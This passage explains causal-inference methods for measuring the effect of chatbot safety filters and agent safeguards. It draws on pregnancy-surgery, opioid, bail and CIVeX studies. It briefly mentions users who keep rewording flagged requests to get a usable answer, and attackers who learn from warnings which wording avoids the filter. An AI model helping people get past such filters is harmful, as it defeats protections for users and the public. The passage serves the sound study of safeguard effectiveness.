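The safety lead improves the result by 20 points regardless of the plan, and none of this improvement comes from the fixes. But runs with a fix tend to have good plans, so a regression estimates that each fix adds 27 points. The lead's direct effect then appears to be only 6.5 points, and the analyst would conclude that fixes explain 68% of the improvement.

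The real results hint at this kind of problem. With testing and fixing held constant, runs in which an agent discovered harm caught 18 points fewer sepsis cases. It is more plausible that bad software leads agents to discover harm than that discovering harm makes software worse, so software quality probably affects the mediator as well as being affected by it.

The AI model that read the transcripts also had access to the outcome of each run. Srinivasan and colleagues instructed it not to reason backwards from the outcome and required a quotation for every behaviour it recorded. It may still have searched harder for evidence of a fix when the software had worked. Hiding the outcomes from the model would remove this risk.

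A second task produced much weaker evidence of mediation. The agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. The safety lead improved the safety score by 0.015, which was not statistically significant. A single agent scored 0.124 higher than the ordinary team, but the same three behaviours accounted for 16% of that gap, and none of the indirect effects was significant.

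The researchers could measure the effect of a fix by randomising it. When an agent in the sepsis task discovers that the software is missing cases, they could copy the run at that point, require a fix in one copy and forbid it in the other. Both copies would start with the same plan and code, so any systematic difference in the final score would come from the fix. Developers can repeat this as often as needed because AI agents can be restarted from a saved state, unlike people, who can't relive a conversation.

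## Surgery and anaesthesia: when every flag leads to a block

The methods so far need some chance variation in what the filter or the model does, and a filter that blocks everything it flags may provide none. If it also warns the user each time, the analyst can't separate the effect of the block from the effect of the warning. Medical researchers have the same difficulty separating the effects of surgery from those of the anaesthesia given with it.

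### Two exposures that always come together

In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration cautioned that anaesthetic drugs given late in pregnancy might affect the child's developing brain. Pitts, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery*, looked for evidence of such an effect in records from Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They compared 31,494 children whose mothers had an appendix or gallbladder removed during pregnancy with 14.3 million children whose mothers did not. The outcome was a diagnosis of a behavioural or emotional disorder, such as ADHD, depression or anxiety.

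Every mother in the first group had both surgery and general anaesthesia, and every mother in the second had neither. Positivity fails completely because no mother had the anaesthesia alone, and a larger database would not change that.

Judea Pearl described a way around this with an imaginary nicotine-free cigarette. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and nothing else in a cigarette affects blood pressure. We could then learn the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes from smokers whose blood pressure has stayed normal, even though nobody has ever smoked one. In 2010 James Robins and Thomas Richardson developed this idea into a theory of *separable effects*, which splits one exposure into parts and uses mediators to cancel out the effect of one part.

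Surgery can affect a child through infection, bleeding, a long hospital stay or an early birth. The nearest thing to anaesthesia without surgery is therefore an operation that had no such after-effects. Pitts and colleagues take the exposed children and reweight them until complications and early births are as common as among the unexposed:

```
risk with anaesthesia but no surgery
   = sum over m of   P(diagnosis | m, both exposures)
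                     × P(m | neither exposure)
```

Here m stands for a pattern of mediators, such as "early birth, no infection". The real analysis also adjusts for the mother's health and background. In an invented example with early birth as the only mediator:

| | Surgery and anaesthesia | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Share born early | 30% | 10% |
| Diagnosis rate if born early | 20% | 18% |
| Diagnosis rate otherwise | 12% | 10% |

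The diagnosis rate is 10.8% with neither exposure and 14.4% with both. With anaesthesia alone it would be 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 12%, or 12.8%. So anaesthesia raises the rate by 2 percentage points, and surgery raises it by another 1.6.

This calculation depends mainly on four assumptions:

1. Surgery affects the diagnosis only through the recorded mediators.
2. Anaesthesia doesn't affect those mediators.
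3. Among mothers with the same recorded background, no hidden factor links the decision to operate, the mediators and the diagnosis.
4. Every kind of mother sometimes has the operation and sometimes doesn't, and every pattern of mediators sometimes occurs among those who do.

Under these assumptions, Pitts and colleagues estimate that anaesthesia alone raises the risk of a diagnosis by age 10 by 13% (95% interval 10% to 16%). Surgery adds another 2%, and the two together raise the risk by 16%.

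The first assumption matters most, because the method attributes to anaesthesia everything that the recorded mediators don't explain. Surgery might also affect the child through inflammation or the painkillers that mothers take afterwards, and the Medicaid records don't capture either. If such routes raised the risk by 10%, the estimated effect of anaesthesia would no longer be statistically significant, and at 13% it would disappear.

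Every exposed mother also had an inflamed organ before her operation, so the effects of inflammation can't be separated from those of surgery and anaesthesia. The researchers analysed the two operations separately and found that anaesthesia had an effect of 10% for appendix removals and 15% for gallbladder removals. This is mildly reassuring, but both groups were ill, so it can't show how anaesthesia affects a healthy mother's child.

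The separable-effects formula is closely related to the front-door formula. To see this, treat surgery as the treatment and anaesthesia as the confounder. The analyst knows who had anaesthesia but can't adjust for it, because it always coincides with surgery, so it might as well be hidden. Early birth carries the whole effect of surgery, and anaesthesia doesn't influence it, so the front-door conditions hold. If 10% of mothers in the example have the operation, the front-door formula gives the diagnosis rate if nobody had surgery but the same 10% still had anaesthesia:

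```
front-door result       =  11.0%
11.0%                   =  0.9 × 10.8%  +  0.1 × (rate with anaesthesia alone)
rate with anaesthesia alone  =  12.8%
```

### A block and a warning

On a filter whose every flag triggers both a block and a warning, the comparison looks like this:

| | Pregnancy study | Chatbot filter |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Decision to operate | Flag |
| Part that works through the mediator | Surgery | Block |
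| Other part | Anaesthesia | Warning |
| Mediator | Complications, early birth | Whether the user obtains a usable answer |
| Outcome | Diagnosis | Harm |

The two parts may have opposite effects, so they are worth separating. In one simulation by Pitts and colleagues, anaesthesia raised the risk by 28%, but surgery was beneficial enough that the combination lowered it by 8%. Similarly, a block could prevent harm while attackers learn from the warning which wording to avoid.

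The first assumption is fairly believable for a filter, because a block probably affects harm mostly by keeping a usable answer from the user. The other three are doubtful. Warned users may stop trying to get an answer, so the warning affects the mediator. Intent affects both the flag and harm. The formula also needs flagged users who obtained a usable answer anyway. If the mediator is the answer in the flagged conversation, there are no such users. If it includes later attempts, the users who succeeded are those who kept rewording their request, and they are probably the most determined.

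Extra data would be a better solution than these assumptions. A developer could easily collect it by withholding the warning from some users, which a surgeon can't do with anaesthesia. The filter would still block every flagged conversation, but only a random selection of the blocked users would see the warning, so nobody would get an answer that the filter would otherwise have stopped.

In the invented example, suppose harm follows 4.7% of flagged conversations that get only a block and 3.7% of those that get a block with a warning. If 7,800 flagged conversations are split evenly between the two, the warning reduces harm by an estimated 1.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.9. A switch from silent to visible downgrades, like the one Anthropic made for Fable 5, could provide a similar comparison without an experiment, but the users before and after the switch might differ.

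This experiment can't measure the effect of the block, because both groups get one. To measure it, the developer has to leave some flagged conversations unblocked, with or without a warning, and the objections to a lottery then apply again.

### What if the software ignored the flag?

An analyst can sometimes avoid a difficult assumption by estimating the effect of a different intervention. *Causal Effects of Intervening Variables in Settings with Unmeasured Confounding* (Wen, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) begins with research on chronic pain, opioids and death. Pain may lead doctors to prescribe opioids, which can kill. It may also shorten lives in other ways, such as through long-term stress, and unmeasured social and psychological factors probably affect both pain and mortality.

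The front-door method can't give the total effect of chronic pain on death here, because pain can also lead to death in ways that don't involve opioids. It also isn't clear what intervention "removing chronic pain" would describe, since no treatment reliably removes it. But a health authority can tell doctors to disregard chronic pain when deciding whether to prescribe opioids. This changes the doctor's perception of the pain for the purpose of prescribing, but not the pain itself.

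Wen and colleagues call the doctor's perception an *intervening variable*:

```
pain → doctor's perception of pain → opioid prescription → death
pain → death
hidden factors → pain
hidden factors → death
```

They assume that the perception always matches the pain in existing records. They prove that, under this assumption, the front-door formula gives the death rate under the new prescribing policy, even though pain also causes death directly. In their other example, which is about hiring, the exposure is an applicant's race, the intervening variable is the race that the application indicates, and the mediator is whether the applicant gets an interview. The formula would estimate the effect of changing the race indicated on the application, while race could still affect the hiring decision in other ways.

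This removes the condition that the exposure's whole effect must pass through the mediator. It also describes a policy that a trial could test, which improves on an earlier reading of the same formula. That reading concerned the outcome if pain stayed as it is but prescriptions became what they would have been without the pain. It requires an assumption about how one person would fare in two incompatible situations, which no experiment can check.

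It must also be true that doctors' perception of pain affects death only through prescriptions, and that pain affects prescriptions only through that perception. There must be no unrecorded factor that affects both pain and prescriptions, or both prescriptions and death. An unrecorded serious illness, such as cancer, could easily affect both prescriptions and death.

For a chatbot, the flag corresponds to pain, and the flag as the blocking software reads it corresponds to the doctor's perception. We now ask how much harm would occur if the blocking software ignored every flag while the rest of the system, including account warnings, still responded to them. The front-door calculation for flagged conversations stays the same, but account warnings no longer make it wrong. In the earlier example with account warnings, it gave −14.9 points, which missed part of the flag's total effect but correctly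 measures the effect of the blocking software's response to flags.

Wen and colleagues also offer a better way to calculate the front-door formula when outcomes are rare. In their simulations of an outcome with a true risk of 1.4%, an established method estimated a negative risk in 90 of 1,000 samples of 100 people, even with all its statistical models approximately right. Their method can't produce impossible values, though an estimate of a rare harm from 100 people would still be very uncertain.

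None of this helps if every flag leads to a block, because the calculation still needs unblocked flags.

### Proxies for intent

The front-door method also gives wrong estimates if blocks depend on intent. When the invented filter blocked 90% of flagged malicious conversations and 50% of flagged benign ones, the front-door estimate was −6.0 points, but the true effect was −16.7. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (Guo, Wen and Shpitser, 2026) gives a way to correct this using *proxies*, which are recorded variables that the hidden confounder influences.

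Suppose the log contains two signs of malicious intent. The first is a disposable email address, which 60% of malicious users and 10% of benign ones have. The second is a risky question in an earlier conversation, which 80% of malicious users and 20% of benign ones have asked. The analyst doesn't know these percentages, or who is malicious, and sees only this:

| Flagged conversations | Share with a disposable address | Harm rate without a block |
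|---|---|---|
| Unblocked, earlier risky question | 46.4% | 22.1% |
| Unblocked, no earlier risky question | 17.1% | 5.1% |
| All flagged conversations | 48.5% | Unknown |

The first two rows differ by 29.3 points in disposable addresses and 17.0 points in harm, so each extra point of disposable addresses goes with 0.58 points more harm. Extending that line to all flagged conversations gives:

```
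harm rate without blocks  =  22.1 + 0.58 × (48.5 − 46.4)  =  23.3%
effect on the flagged     =   6.6 − 23.3                  =  −16.7 points
```

Harm actually followed 6.6% of flagged conversations, and the true effect is −16.7. The line is a simple case of what the paper calls a *bridge function*. It converts the proxy into the harm rate that each kind of user would produce, without anyone having to work out which kind each user is.

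The calculation works only if the proxies meet three requirements. Among unblocked flagged users with the same intent, those who asked an earlier risky question must be just as likely to cause harm as the rest. Among users with the same intent, the email address must be unrelated to the earlier question and to whether the filter blocks. And each proxy must occur at different rates among malicious and benign users.

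The third requirement is part of a condition called *completeness*. A yes-or-no proxy can distinguish only two kinds of user. If fraudsters, stalkers, malware writers and curious teenagers carry different risks, each proxy needs at least four values, and the frequencies of those values have to vary in sufficiently different ways across the four kinds. The analyst can't test from the log whether the proxies meet this condition.

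Guo and colleagues give three sets of conditions, which differ in what the proxies may be related to. Among users with the same intent, the first set allows the earlier question to be related to the flag, and the second instead allows the email address to be related to it. The third is stricter, but it lets the analyst recover the whole hidden pattern, including how common each kind of user is. The kinds are unlabelled, so the analyst would learn that 77% of flagged users belong to one group but would have to infer from its harm rate that it is the malicious one.

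Sign-up or payment information is probably the best source for the first proxy, because users provide it before they write any prompt. One example is a payment card that its owner later reports stolen. Risk scores from earlier conversations could be the second proxy. The current prompt's score would be a poor choice if the system acts only on the most serious flags, because the score would then directly affect whether the system blocks the prompt.

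Even good candidates could fail. The earlier risky question affects harm directly if it brought a warning that deterred the user. Skill is a bigger worry, because a careful attacker uses an ordinary email address, avoids suspicious questions and does more damage than a careless one. Both signs would then depend on skill as well as intent, and the line would give the wrong harm rate.

Guo and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated data that satisfied all three sets of conditions. In the simulation with yes-or-no variables, the true effect was 0.258:

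| Cases | Ordinary front-door | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.159 | 0.231 | 0.237 | 0.163 |
| 3,000 | 0.161 | 0.259 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| 6,000 | 0.161 | 0.257 | 0.258 | 0.249 |

More data make the ordinary front-door estimate more precise but don't reduce its bias. The proxy estimates are close to the truth on average once there are 3,000 cases, but they are erratic with 1,000. At that size, a typical estimate under the first set of conditions misses by about 0.12, almost half the effect. A more elaborate estimator for the third set averaged 260 billion, although the effect can't exceed 1. It is unstable because it divides by small differences between groups, and limiting those divisions brought the average down to 0.333.

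Real proxies for intent may be weaker than simulated ones, and harm is rarer than most simulated outcomes, so a developer would probably need far more than 3,000 flagged conversations. Some of those conversations would also have to be left unblocked, because the analyst needs their harm rates to fit the line.

### Bounds when every flag leads to a block

Suppose the invented filter has no time-outs and blocks all 7,800 conversations that it flags. Harm follows 4.7% of them. Without an assumption about what these users would otherwise have done, the analyst can only consider the extremes. Perhaps none of the conversations would have led to harm without the filter, or perhaps all of them would have:

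```
highest possible effect  =  4.7 −   0  =   +4.7 points
lowest possible effect   =  4.7 − 100  =  −95.3 points
true effect              =  4.7 − 23.3 =  −18.6 points
```

The range is 100 points wide, and more conversations would not narrow it. At its upper end, the filter itself caused all 364 harms that followed a block. If the analyst assumes that blocks never cause harm, the upper end falls to 0. That assumption is plausible for malware requests, but less so when someone in a mental health crisis gets an error message instead of a reply.

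The lower end requires outside knowledge. If criminologists could show that at most 30% of people who obtain usable malware use it, and that this limit covers everyone the filter flags, the effect would lie between −25.3 and 0. It would still be possible that the filter has no effect, but larger reductions would be ruled out.

The bounds are much narrower across all traffic, because the filter flags few conversations. If a flag has no effect on anyone else, the filter changes the overall harm rate by somewhere between −7.4 and +0.4 points. That range is 7.8 points wide, which equals the share of conversations the filter flags. A developer whose filter rarely triggers can therefore usefully bound the total harm it prevents or causes, even while knowing almost nothing about its effect on the people it blocks.

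### Bounds for machine-assisted decisions

*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) narrows such bounds for systems that advise a human decision-maker. The paper considers a hospital that ran a randomised trial of one diagnostic model and now wants to replace it with a newer one. Repeating the trial for every update would be impractical.

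Their main assumption, *counterfactual correctness*, is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome for a person than an incorrect one would have. They also assume that people rely more on models with a better record. Because a doctor is more likely to follow a more accurate model, its correct predictions help at least as much as those of a less accurate model, and its incorrect predictions do at least as much damage.

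The main assumption is false if trial data show that patients on whom two models disagreed did better, on average, under the model that was wrong. The opposite result wouldn't prove the assumption true, because correct predictions could still have harmed some of those patients.

The researchers tested the method on simulated alerts to judges, using data from a real experiment on bail decisions. An alert marks a defendant as unlikely to appear in court. The outcome runs from 0 to 1 and rewards court appearances, with a small penalty for requiring bail. The table shows how wide the bounds on the average outcome were, compared with an earlier method by two of the same researchers:

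| Alert system to evaluate | Available data | Defendants with an alert | Width, earlier method | Width, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Trial of a stricter system | 80.2% | 0.704 | 0.331 |
| New risk score | Trial of the old score | 45.6% | 0.362 | 0.121 |
| Strict threshold | No alerts yet | 28.1% | 0.281 | 0.140 |
| Low threshold | No alerts yet | 80.2% | 0.802 | 0.454 |

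All the bounds contained the true value. In the last two rows, the earlier method's bounds are as wide as the share of defendants with an alert, just as the width of the invented filter's bounds equals its share of flags. The new method's bounds are narrower because it uses the outcomes from before the alerts. A correct alert can't make things worse for a defendant who would have skipped court, so the outcome from before the alerts sets a minimum, while for a false alert it sets a maximum.

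This also means that bounds based only on data from before any alerts can never rule out that the alerts make no difference. Each minimum and maximum comes from the outcome without an alert, so that outcome always lies inside the range.

The method requires knowing which predictions were correct. In the simulation, Zhang and colleagues knew whether each defendant would have skipped court if released without bail. When they hid this for defendants who had to post bail, the bounds for the strict threshold widened from 0.140 to 0.204 but still contained the true value. For a chatbot filter, we would need to know whether each flagged user was malicious, and the log doesn't record that.

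If expert reviewers could supply counterfactual correctness for the filter that blocks every flag, blocks would never increase harm from malicious users and never reduce harm from benign ones. The effect on flagged conversations would then lie between −72.3 and roughly 0 points. This range is narrower than before, but still too wide to tell a very effective filter from a useless one. The assumption is also slightly false in the invented example, where blocks reduce harm among benign users from 1% to 0.2%.

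### Act, reject, experiment or abstain

Software can also check whether the data determine an action's effect before anyone takes the action. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) proposes such a check for AI agents that use tools, for example to change databases or restart servers. Existing safeguards check that a command is valid and that the agent has permission to run it, but not whether the action will have the effect that past records suggest.

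CIVeX starts with a causal diagram that somebody else has supplied. It looks for a back-door or front-door adjustment that would determine the action's effect, and then returns one of four verdicts:

- **Execute:** The data determine the effect, the cost is acceptable, and even a cautious estimate of the benefit is not negative.
- **Reject:** The data determine the effect, but the cautious estimate is negative or the cost is too high.
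- **Experiment:** The data don't determine the effect, but the agent can try the action cheaply and undo it.
- **Abstain:** The data don't determine the effect, and a trial would be too costly or irreversible.

In Rovai's worked example, an agent proposes adding an index to a database to speed it up. In the diagram, query volume and write volume affect both the decision to add an index and the time saved. After adjusting for both, CIVeX estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds. The cautious estimate, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval, is 2.85 milliseconds, so the verdict is to execute. If the diagram also contained a hidden common cause, the verdict would be to experiment or abstain.

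Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 synthetic cases. In 840 of them, a strong hidden confounder made harmful actions look beneficial and beneficial ones look harmful. The score in the table rewards useful actions and correct refusals, and penalises harmful actions and, less heavily, missed opportunities:

| Method, strongly confounded cases | Harmful actions taken | Correct decisions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
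| Knowing the true effects | 0% | 100% | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 84.9% | 2.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge | 1.0% | 72.2% | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge | 0% | 65.2% | 1.65 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | 45.5% | 0.99 |
| Trusting the pattern in the logs | 28.3% | 24.0% | −0.27 |

CIVeX took no harmful action in any of the 1,890 cases. In the other 1,050, where confounding was mild, this caution led CIVeX to the right decision only 79.9% of the time, while trusting the logs was right every time. On a further 7,470 cases with realistic data about infants' health, CIVeX took 10 harmful actions, while always acting would have produced 487.

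In the strongly confounded cases, CIVeX does better than refusing every action only because of its experiments. Without them, its score falls from 2.23 to 0.99, the same as refusing every action. The benchmark also idealised these experiments by supplying perfectly randomised data for each one. Real experiments take time, may be too small and can hurt people.

The other weakness is that CIVeX relies on the diagram it is given. Rovai shows that the chance of taking a harmful action is at most 5% per case, but only if the diagram is correct. In the strongly confounded cases, the diagram indicated that a hidden confounder existed. Rovai also tested some incorrect diagrams, in which he relabelled known confounders as hidden. That error makes CIVeX more cautious, and it again took no harmful actions. He didn't test the dangerous error, which is omitting a confounder from the diagram. An agent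 with such a diagram could adjust for the wrong variables and take a harmful action with a convincing certificate.

A developer could apply the same rules to a proposal to stop blocking some category of flagged requests. If every flag leads to a block and the diagram includes hidden intent, the effect can't be determined from the log, so CIVeX can't return a verdict of "execute". For requests to write spam, a short trial might do little enough harm and be reversible enough for CIVeX to recommend an experiment. For requests about biological weapons, it would abstain because nobody can undo an attack. The blocks would then stay in place, with their effect unmeasured.
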